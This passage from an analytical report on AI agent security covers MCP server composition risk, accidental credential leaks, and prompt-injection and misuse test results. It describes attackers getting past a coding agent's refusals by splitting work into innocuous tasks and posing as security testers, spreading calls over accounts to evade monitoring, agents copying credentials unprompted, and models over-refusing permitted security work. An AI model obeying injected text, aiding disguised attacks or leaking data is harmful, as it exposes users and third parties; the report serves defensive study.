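Combination explains only part of the excess. A high-risk set needs at least one server that takes untrusted input, and with these percentages only 24% of random pairs and 75% of random sets of ten contain one. Random sets therefore could not reach the company's figures, however the traits were paired. Either the estimate concerns sets that people don't choose at random, or Pynt counted risk differently for several servers than for one. Its figures for three, five and ten servers almost exactly match what would result if each server independently added a risk of about 22%, more than twice the 9% it reports for a single server, and outsiders cannot tell why without the formula.

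The 92% figure for ten servers is the probability that a system is high-risk, meaning that two traits occur together, whether or not anyone attacks it. VentureBeat reported it as "a 92% probability of exploitation", but it doesn't measure that. It also doesn't estimate how many systems could leak data, because the definition of high-risk doesn't require a way to send data out. That definition is reasonable for some kinds of harm, since an agent that reads hostile text and can run code may do damage without sending anything. For example, Pynt describes an agent that ran an attacker's code after reading a crafted email.

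The risk of a data leak can be roughly calculated from the counts in *Mind Your Server*. If a user picked servers at random from that sample, three servers would together have all three abilities about 1% of the time, and ten servers about 21% of the time. Only two of the 1,360 servers had all three abilities by themselves, and a set of ten would include at least one of those about 1.5% of the time. Almost all of the 21% therefore comes from combining servers that each lack at least one ability. Real users don't choose at random, and someone who wants help with both mail and web research will have all three abilities after connecting far fewer servers. The calculation supports the idea that combining servers creates most of the risk, even though Pynt's particular figures do not.

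### Proofs about safe parts and unsafe wholes

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with a small mathematical model. A system has a set of capabilities, and rules define which new capabilities they produce together. A rule applies only when every capability it requires is present. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is the result of starting with *A*, applying every rule that fits, adding the results and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing from a fixed list of forbidden capabilities.

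Take two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, a forbidden capability *f*, and a single rule by which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Then:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

A data leak caused by an outsider fits the same pattern, with three capabilities instead of two. If every rule required only one capability, checking tools one at a time would be enough, because the combined set could reach only what some member could already reach alone. In this model, every subset of a safe set is also safe, so removing a tool never creates a danger.

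The proof assumes that a system never loses a capability it has gained. This fits an agent that keeps everything it has read in its context, but not a host that blocks outgoing messages once the agent has opened private data. Someone must also list the forbidden outcomes and the rules correctly, and a newly connected tool may add rules that nobody has written down. The model doesn't include probabilities, so it treats a chain that leaks in eight of ten runs the same as one that almost never leaks.

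Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. Spera found joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. These requirements arose in ordinary tasks, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure does not measure danger. A replication on two more datasets was pending, and Spera's method is the subject of a provisional patent.

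Many older computer security proofs about confidentiality use some version of noninterference, the requirement that what an uncleared person sees must not depend on secret inputs. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) examines whether several such properties still hold when two systems that satisfy them are connected. The properties generally hold if the systems run side by side or if one passes its output to the other. They don't generally hold under feedback, where each system's output can become the other's input, although McLean identifies two that do.

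Zakinthinos and Lee proved that composing systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a composition method that preserves it even with feedback. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied a version of noninterference that several practical programming tools enforce. They showed that two systems that each satisfy it can be insecure when run in parallel.

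Agents contain a lot of feedback, because the model uses one tool's result to write the next call and then receives that call's result. A developer therefore can't infer from these proofs that secure tools will make a secure agent. The proofs don't show that the agent will be insecure either. They apply to components that meet exact mathematical conditions and have inputs and outputs labelled secret or public, and a language model isn't guaranteed to meet these requirements.

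### Leaks without an attacker

Noninterference rules out accidental leaks as well as attacks, and agents do leak data by accident. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents 147 tasks using eight trusted servers, with no attacker and no planted instructions. They put fake credentials in places such as configuration files and databases, then searched the agents' later tool calls for the same strings.

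Some tasks, such as copying everything in a folder, required the agent to copy the credentials. Others asked only for a summary, a report or a script, which the agent could have written without the credentials. On this second group of tasks, agents still carried credentials across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on which of five models they used.

The boundary could lie between two servers, two tools or two locations, so these rates might count copying a password from one file to another on the same computer, and they don't measure leaks to outsiders. But if an agent can copy a password into a report unprompted, it can also copy one into a public issue. An accidental leak therefore needs only two of the three abilities, reading private data and sending it out. A developer would still have to test for accidental leaks even if it kept all hostile text away from the agent.

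The results depended heavily on where the data came from and where it went. With GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% on some routes to 74.4% on others, and the problem occurred mostly in tasks that moved data out of a browser. Li and colleagues found that the type of route accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. A developer who tested only the routes with a 0% rate would not have found the problem on the others.

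## Users who supply the tools for their own misuse

In the attacks described so far, the user was the victim, and an outsider had to plant text where the agent would read it and hope the model followed it. A user who wants to cause harm has a much easier job because they can choose the tools, write new ones, approve every confirmation request and ask again after a refusal. If the example assistant can find a stranger's home address but has no mailbox to send threats from, its user can connect one.

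### Capabilities and affordances

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an auditing framework in 2023 that separates what a model can do from what its surroundings let it do. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo use the term *affordances* for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. Internet access is an affordance, and so is each connected tool. The framework defines a system's capabilities relative to its affordances:

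- *Absolute capabilities* are what the system could do given any affordances at all, including ones it lacks.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do with the affordances it has now.
- *Reachable capabilities* are what it could do with its present affordances and any others it could go on to obtain.

On launch day, the example assistant's model can already write a frightening letter. Once the user adds the mail connector, sending that letter becomes a contextual capability, even though the model has not changed.

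Testing an agent with the tools it has at launch measures its contextual capabilities, which may be enough if the product's tools are fixed. In an open ecosystem, users can connect any tool that exists or that they can write, so the agent's reachable capabilities come close to its absolute ones.

The tools and resources that users supply for misuse can be quite ordinary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which the model had to break into a widely used web browser without any human guidance. It had the browser's source code, working builds, web access, common research tools such as debuggers, and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that each handle part of the task). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the browser's protections, and after 12 more hours it had one for the official release. Security researchers use debuggers every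 day, so a directory reviewer would have little reason to reject one.

Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish capability from *propensity*, the tendency to do one thing rather than another when both are possible. Refusal training lowers a model's propensity to help with harm but leaves most of its capabilities in place. An added tool extends those capabilities, and the developer has to hope that it doesn't change the propensity.

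### What an added tool changes

A tool can give the agent an ability it lacked, as the mail connector does. The user could often have run the same tool by hand, so the extra harm comes from the agent's skill, speed and persistence in using it. A person can send ten threatening messages without help, but an agent can write a thousand different ones and answer the replies, which would take a person a lot of work.

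Tools also make it easier to divide a harmful task into calls that look ordinary. Honest users also ask an agent to look up an address, check a calendar or send an email. OpenAI lists dividing tasks this way among the threats it considered for Astra, and notes that a user can also spread the steps over several sessions, accounts or products. It therefore assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns as well as for single responses. A user who writes a server has a further advantage, because they also write the descriptions the model uses to work out what each tool is for.

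Finally, a tool can move the harmful step outside what the developer's classifiers monitor. OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra scans conversations with a fast classifier that checks whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. If it does, a second model decides whether the response is too dangerous to release. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers read the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing text. All of these monitor the model and its conversation, so if the user's own server takes a harmless-looking input and does the damage on another machine, the developer sees only the input and whatever the server returns.

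This gap matters less when the server does more of the harm itself, because the model then contributes less. A user whose server could do everything alone would not need the agent. The gap is most serious when the model does skilled work whose purpose becomes clear only after the server has received it.

A second monitor on Astra helps little here because OpenAI uses it to check the model's tool use for signs of misalignment, such as transferring data without authorisation or making destructive changes the user didn't request. An agent that faithfully carries out a malicious user's instructions does neither of these things.

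### The 2025 espionage campaign

All three effects matter in a case Anthropic made public in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to other software through MCP servers.

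Most of that software consisted of standard, freely available security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The servers let the agent run commands on remote machines, operate a browser and analyse code, so it could use the result of one step to choose the next. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Skilled attackers could have operated the same scanners themselves, but would have needed far more people to match that pace.

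The attackers got past Claude's refusals by presenting the work as small technical tasks, without the context that would have revealed its purpose, and by claiming to be employees of a legitimate security firm who were testing defences. Real security firms run the same scanners in such tests, so a single tool call gave Claude little evidence that the story was false.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it investigated the operation's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

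Monitoring an account over time can catch misuse that a check on each call would miss. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of an ordinary programmer's calls and 1% of an attacker's. Neither rate would justify blocking a call, but over 1,000 calls the programmer would get about one flag and the attacker about ten. However, the agent will have made many of the calls before this difference becomes clear.

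The only detailed account of the campaign is Anthropic's own, and it didn't include the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the same attackers. Outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to verify its results. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Astra's work on the browser a year later suggests the obstacle has shrunk.

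### From AgentHarm to current misuse tests

The best-known early test of this kind of misuse is *AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues. It had 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and 104 synthetic tools that imitated real services without affecting anything. It measured whether the model refused and how much of the task it completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the requests, but only 16.7% when the researchers added a simple jailbreak, a standard text meant to defeat refusals. Its average score for completing the tasks rose from 13.5% to 68.7%.

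These models are long out of date, and the percentages don't describe current ones. Measuring willingness separately from ability is still useful, because a model that agrees to a harmful task and then fails at it is less dangerous than one that completes it, and a test that counts only refusals scores both the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports three tests of misuse by agents. The malicious coding test uses 61 requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as help making malware or software for spying on someone without consent. Another 61 are sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for weaknesses. The model has Claude Code's standard tools and usual system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but not the extra safeguards that may protect the released product. Anthropic runs each request ten times.

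In the test for malicious computer use, the model can operate a graphical desktop and a command line in an isolated environment. The 112 tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, making and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Anthropic again tests the model without further protections.

| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
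|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% | 81.7% |

Sonnet 5 refused the most malicious coding requests, but it also failed on more than 8% of the permitted ones. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it reported that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones. Much security work looks the same whether the person asking is an attacker or a defender, so a developer can't simply make refusals stricter.

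An average refusal rate also doesn't show how many attempts a user needs. Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 67 of its 610 runs on malicious coding requests, a rate that could arise in different ways. If the failures all came from the same seven requests, asking again would gain a user nothing on the other 54. If each attempt at any request instead had an independent 11% chance of getting through, a user who tried ten times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.89¹⁰).

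The third test measures whether a model could run an influence campaign on social media. The model works in a simulation of several platforms, with tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting and tracking how posts perform. In one scenario it tries to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between groups within a country. The campaign lasts several simulated weeks, and the platforms ban accounts and limit how often the model can post. Anthropic made the simulation harder for Opus 5. The model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, and its operator may change the objective halfway through.

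To measure ability separately from willingness, Anthropic runs this test on a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less training to refuse. It makes eight attempts per scenario at each of three levels of difficulty and reports the median score at the hardest level. Out of 32 points, the helpful-only Opus 5 scored 23.5 for voter suppression and 26 for polarisation, compared with 21 and 24 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, but it doesn't say what score would change that conclusion. The fully trained models refused both tasks.

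A user who gets past the refusals can therefore use a fairly capable model. In Apollo's terms, the helpful-only score measures the model's contextual capability with one set of simulated affordances. A better tool for acquiring accounts could raise that score without any change to the model.

Testing the model without its other safeguards also leaves out how the product responds to a flagged request. When certain classifiers flag a conversation with Opus 5, the product can switch to Opus 4.8. The older model refused fewer of the malicious computer tasks, and Anthropic found the combination slightly worse on some measures of behaviour than Opus 5 alone. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

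In September 2026, Anthropic ran the same three kinds of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so a newer model is not always more cautious. The influence-campaign test appears again in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews section by section.

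### OpenAI's tests with connected plugins

Anthropic chose the tools in all three of its tests. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra is closer to an open ecosystem because it includes ChatGPT conversations in which the model can act through connected plugins. The conversations represent difficult examples from real use, and the graders judge the model's actions as well as its final answer. Astra was better than earlier models at recognising harm in such requests and avoiding harmful actions.

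This is the most relevant of the misuse tests because it measures behaviour with tools beyond a browser and a code runner. But OpenAI doesn't name the plugins in its description or say who wrote them. Examples from past use can also only include tools that people had already connected, so they leave out any server an attacker writes after launch.

OpenAI separately scores how safely its models handle cybersecurity requests, from 0 for a clearly prohibited response to 1 for a safe and permitted one. Some tests run in agentic environments, where the model can act as well as answer. The more realistic agentic tests start from records of real cyber-related use.

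| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations from real use | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Synthetic agentic environments | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Agentic environments built from real records | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only in the most realistic setting, and all the differences are small. An average near 1 can also include a few serious failures among many safe responses. Counting how often a determined user eventually succeeds is a better way to measure protection against such users.

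### Do refusals follow intent?

There is a good argument that misuse safeguards should work with any tool. A request to threaten somebody is harmful whether the message goes through Gmail or a server the user wrote. If the model recognises the purpose and refuses, it never calls the tool. Account enforcement doesn't depend on the tool either, because a suspended user loses access to the agent and everything connected to it. On this view, a developer doesn't have to test every mail connector to know that its model won't send threats.

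Anthropic's influence-campaign test offers some support, because its fully trained models still refused after Anthropic substantially changed the simulation and what the tools required. The espionage case supports the point about accounts, since Anthropic found and banned attackers using servers it had never reviewed.

Safeguards can depend heavily on who is asking. OpenAI's Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a security flaw) without special access, and 92% in Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. Anthropic similarly releases one model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

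But a model has to infer intent from what the user writes and what the tools appear to do, and a malicious user can misrepresent both. In the espionage case, the attackers hid their purpose and Claude helped them. The influence-campaign test involves no such deception. Its instructions describe a plain violation of Anthropic's rules, so the refusals show only that the model recognises an openly harmful project when it has those particular tools.

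Astra is better than its predecessors at resisting deceptive requests. OpenAI measured a successful refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra and 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier models. An attacker that played no part in Astra's training wrote half of the prompts, so the improvement probably extends beyond the attacks used in training. OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and uses a safeguard called "safety context" to combine warning signs from several conversations. This is a reasonable response to users who split up a task, but those tests cover what people disclose in conversation, and a chain of tool calls may reveal much less.

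Anthropic's refusal rates give reason to doubt that refusals depend only on a general ability to recognise bad intent. If they did, the four models should rank in roughly the same order on the coding and computer-use tests. Instead, Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate in coding and the highest in computer use, while Sonnet 5 had the highest in coding and the third highest in computer use. However, the two tests used different requests as well as different tools, so either could have caused the change in ranking.

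Account enforcement has different weaknesses. The attacker in the earlier calculation, who collected ten flags in 1,000 calls, could spread the calls over ten accounts and collect about one flag on each, the same as an honest programmer. A developer then has to work out that the accounts belong to the same attacker. When another company builds a product on OpenAI's models, it can attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everybody else. Without that identifier, OpenAI may struggle to tell one malicious customer from thousands of ordinary ones. Suspension also comes too late for irreversible harms, such as publishing a stranger's address.

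To test the argument directly, a developer could give a model the same harmful request many times and change only the tools, including some with misleading descriptions. If the refusal rate stayed the same, the developer would have good grounds for extending its claim to untested tools. Anthropic's three tests don't vary the tools in this way, and OpenAI doesn't mention doing so in its description of its plugin test.

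## Whether results on tested tools carry over to untested ones

The problem of untested tools also arises with prompt injection, where developers have published more evidence. They attack the same model in several settings, such as a browser and a code repository, and report each result separately. If the model resists planted instructions equally well in web pages and in code, its developer has some reason to expect similar resistance when the model reads an untested issue tracker. If resistance varies widely between settings, each result is good evidence only about the tools in that test.

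System cards usually report these results by *surface*, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. Moving to a new surface is similar, though not identical, to adding a connector, because in both cases the hostile text reaches the model in a different form and the agent can take different actions after reading it. Each figure also depends on the attacker, the number of attempts and the product's safeguards, which often change along with the surface.

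### One model on several surfaces

In February 2026, Anthropic reported testing Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment against Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. Shade made 200 attempts at each goal and never succeeded, even when the model had no extra safeguards.

The same model was much more vulnerable to attack when it operated a graphical desktop. According to VentureBeat, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later desktop test, so a different result in just one or two scenarios would change them a lot.

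The desktop test used a stronger attacker, so some of the gap between 0% and 78.6% may come from the attacker rather than the surface. The old desktop attacker had scored 0% against the previous model, Opus 4.5, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to find one that would put more pressure on its models. VentureBeat presents the results as one attack tried on two systems, which makes the surface appear to explain the whole gap.

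The July 2026 card for Opus 5 allows a better comparison because Anthropic ran four models on the same three surfaces. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 desktop scenarios. In the browser, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without product safeguards. All four models used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

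| Model | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 looked very safe in coding and on the desktop, but its attack success rate in the browser was 66 times as high as in coding. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four models in coding and in the browser, but only third on the desktop. A generally stronger attacker would raise every model's rate without changing their order, so the attacks or the surfaces must also differ in kind. Which of the two is responsible hardly matters to a developer trying to predict the rate on a new surface, because the coding result was a poor guide to the browser result either way.

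Even the effect of a single setting can reverse between coding and browser use. In coding, 7.03% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded with extended thinking on and 17.44% with it off. In the browser, 31.5% succeeded with thinking on and 17.8% with it off. A developer that had tested only in coding would have turned thinking on as a precaution, making the model easier to hijack in the browser.

Product safeguards also carried over unevenly. Anthropic's *probes* are automated checks that flag text in a tool's result that looks like an injected instruction, before the model acts on it. Switching them on cut the attack rate for Opus 4.8 with thinking by 70% in coding, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but by only 28% on the desktop, from 7.14% to 5.11%.

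In the browser, Anthropic tested *auto mode*, which combines probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. With auto mode and thinking on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against the other three models. This is much better protection than any of the models provides alone. Anthropic ran the browser test in its Cowork product, which always uses at least the probes, so Cowork's users were not exposed to the 31.5% rate measured for a model alone. But Anthropic reports auto mode's effect only in the browser, and it may not work as well elsewhere, since the results for probes were uneven.

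Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts may get them noticed. This is a fair reason to expect lower attack success rates in practice, but it is weaker for popular connectors, because an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, connect the same public server and rehearse the attack on their own account.

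### The Gray Swan benchmark

Several developers now report results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other model developers, and British and American government institutes. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use. Participants in a red-teaming competition looked for text that would make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Anthropic used 1,130 of the resulting attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

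The main result is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. It was 2.0% for Opus 5 without additional safeguards, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The lowest probability for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

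The models' ranking changed again in these results. Sonnet 5 did worst of the four Claude models here, though it did best in coding and in the browser. Mythos 5 came close to Opus 5. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but a buyer who relied on that result would not have expected Mythos 5's 29.7% rate in the browser.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a larger set of 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition. With safeguards enabled, the rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was seven percentage points higher than in Anthropic's test, possibly because the newer attacks were better or because the two companies tested Sol with different safeguards. For the same reasons, comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% does not show how much the two models differ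 in resistance.

A low score on the benchmark is good evidence that a model resists attacks developed against other models, because the organisers chose attacks that worked on several. But every model is tested with the same tools, so the score doesn't show whether that resistance carries over to untested ones. The published rate is also an average over the scenarios, so a model could do very well overall and still have one or two tools through which attackers nearly always succeed.

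### Instructions on a message board

One of OpenAI's alignment tests placed hostile text in an unusual channel, a simulated message board stored in the browser's cache. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with no internet connection. Posts on the board encouraged the agents to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. The test was meant to measure unwanted communication between agents, but such posts are also prompt injections.

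OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and did what the posts asked 52% of the time. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against the same model succeeded only 3.1% of the time, even though skilled people wrote the attacks. OpenAI designed the message board to provoke this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The result is still strong evidence that a model can resist most expert attacks through familiar tools but fail badly when instructions appear elsewhere.

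Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples and took none of the harmful actions OpenAI was looking for. Whatever made Astra more resistant to ordinary injections may therefore also have helped here.

### How far improvements extend

The best argument for carry-over is that newer models often improve on every surface at once. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, with thinking on and safeguards off, the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 13 in both coding and desktop use, and by a factor of about nine in the browser. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of almost three. Such broad progress would be surprising if training had only taught the model to recognise particular attacks in particular tools.

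OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. On its automated tests of indirect injection, where the attack is hidden in third-party content, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. OpenAI also tested its models in realistic messaging, email, project-management and sales applications, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. This test measures mistakes more than attacks, but it covers more of the tools that people connect at work.

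Smaller models seem to be improving too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its card, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

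The size of an improvement carries over less well than its direction. OpenAI's automated tests imply that failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while Astra's improvement over Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark was only about threefold. The two tests count failures differently, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. But we would expect a larger gain on OpenAI's own test, because OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, so they are a better guide to how the models would handle unfamiliar attacks.

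Mythos 5 is a clear exception to across-the-board improvement. Its attack rate was about a sixteenth of Opus 4.8's in coding but almost the same in the browser. OpenAI found a similar exception in 2025 when it compared ChatGPT agent with Operator, its earlier browsing agent. In the visual browser, ChatGPT agent was six percentage points better at ignoring irrelevant instructions than the version of Operator built on the o3 model. But it was two points worse at resisting theft of data already in the conversation and eight points worse, at 67%, at resisting theft of data it would first have to fetch.

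ChatGPT agent's best score for resisting attacks, 99.5%, was with a text-based browser. OpenAI generated the attacks for that test synthetically, whereas those for the visual browser came from scenarios that red-teamers found. A developer could easily have quoted 99.5% as the agent's resistance to attacks in web pages, although its score for resisting data theft through the visual browser was more than 30 points lower.

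Comparisons over time are also unreliable if the test changes. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an 8.0% attack rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, using an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8, a later model, is not clear evidence of a decline, because professional red-teamers supplied the attacks in the newer test. A safeguard's design can also make a large difference. In the earlier test, Anthropic's old safeguards reduced the 8.0% only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

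### Tests with real MCP servers

Neither company names a third-party MCP server in describing these injection tests. The closest academic evidence is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with real servers, where leak rates varied widely between chains of tools and between models. They compared models on only one chain, so the models that did best on it might not do best with another set of servers.

The one chain that never leaked may not have been safer than the others. If the model just failed to call such unrelated tools in sequence, a more capable model might succeed and leak data with the same tools and the same attack. A developer who counts every failed attack through an unfamiliar connector as resistance may be including attacks that failed only because the model couldn't carry them out.

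### What a saturated test shows

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. OpenAI has stopped using two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for this reason. Anthropic has also retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and says Claude models have saturated most public injection benchmarks.

A saturated test still has some value because it shows that a model resists a known set of attacks through a known set of tools, and it lets the developer notice if a later model suddenly fails. Retiring the "Connectors" test frees effort for harder ones, but it leaves readers without a separate score for the tools that users are most likely to add. OpenAI describes its current automated tests by the type of attack, not by the tool that delivers it.

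Saturation can end as soon as the attacker improves. The desktop attacker scored 0% against Opus 4.5, and its replacement scored 78.6% against Opus 4.6. In coding, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the February 2026 card, but in July it succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against the later Opus 4.8, again with 200 attempts, thinking on and safeguards off. Opus 4.8 may have been less resistant than Opus 4.6, but Gray Swan also keeps improving Shade, so at least part of the change probably came from the attacker. The earlier zero was correct for the attacker of the time, but a developer who treated it as a lasting property of the model would have been wrong within months.

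Changing the tools can have the same effect, even if the attacks are no better. A model might ignore the planted instructions in all 500 emails in a fixed test. It could still follow the same instruction if a database connector returned it in a field labelled "required next step", because it may have learned to distrust sentences in the body of an email but not labels in a table. Adding another 500 emails would give the developer more confidence about email but no new information about databases.

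The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an optimistic reading of the finding that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser environments. The result is impressive because the attacks came from professionals and the environments were not used in training. But it applies to Opus 5 with auto mode, in Anthropic's own product. Without safeguards and with thinking on, attackers succeeded in 11 of the same 129 environments. Another company that built an agent on Opus 5 without comparable protection could not assume the same result, and neither could a Cowork user who connected a tool unlike a browser.

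Tests that the developer can't see in advance are less likely to overstate how well a model resists attacks. When Gray Swan ran the Agent Red Teaming benchmark on Opus 4.6, the attack success rate within 100 attempts was 14.8% without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Thinking had improved resistance in earlier Claude models, and Anthropic did not see the reversal in its other prompt injection tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had no access to the 19 scenarios or the model's outputs, so it couldn't fully investigate the reversal, but this also meant that nobody could have tuned the model to those scenarios.

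### Holding out whole families of tools

Developers already keep some attackers and environments out of training to test whether protection extends to new cases. OpenAI tests jailbreaks with attackers that played no part in training, and considers Astra's better results against them promising evidence that its robustness generalises. Anthropic keeps its browser test environments out of training. These tests measure whether protection carries over to new attackers and new web pages, but a developer would have to keep some tools out of training to measure whether it carries over to new tools.

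A test of whether safeguards carry over to new tools should hold back whole families of tools from training. A family should include all the tools that handle similar content and offer similar actions, such as mail, issue trackers, shared documents, databases or payment services. If a developer trains an agent to resist instructions in Gmail and then tests it on another company's mail connector, the text arrives in much the same form and the agent can take much the same actions. A good result would show carry-over between mail connectors, which is useful but much easier to achieve than carry-over to a different family.

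With twelve families, the experiment might go as follows:

1. Set aside three families. Keep them out of safety training, the tuning of probes and classifiers, and the writing of the agent's standing instructions.
2. Develop the safeguards with the other nine families.
3. Attack the agent through the three families it has not encountered and record the attack success rate for each.
4. Repeat with a different three families until each of the twelve has had a turn outside.
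5. Develop the safeguards once more with all twelve families and run the same attacks again.

Each family then has two rates. Let *h* be the rate when the developer held the family out and *s* the rate when it was included. The difference, *h* − *s*, is the cost of being unfamiliar. These invented figures show why both rates are necessary:

| Family | Included (*s*) | Held out (*h*) | Difference |
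|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Issue trackers | 6% | 7% | 1 point |
| Payment services | 1% | 9% | 8 points |

In this example, issue trackers are hard to protect, but the safeguards work almost as well on untested trackers as on tested ones. Payment services are easy to protect once the developer has worked on them, but quite exposed before that. More varied training might therefore help with payment services, while trackers probably need a different kind of safeguard. A developer who measured only the held-out rates, 7% and 9%, might wrongly conclude that the two families had the same problem.

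The scenarios have to match as closely as possible. The attacker should want the same private data and have the same number of attempts in each, and only one tool should change at a time. For example, the planted text could arrive first in a web page and then in a tracker comment, while the file to be stolen and the way to send it out stay the same. Developers could then tell whether a new source of text causes more trouble than a new way to send data out. They can't make this comparison from Anthropic's results because its three surfaces differ in all these respects at once.

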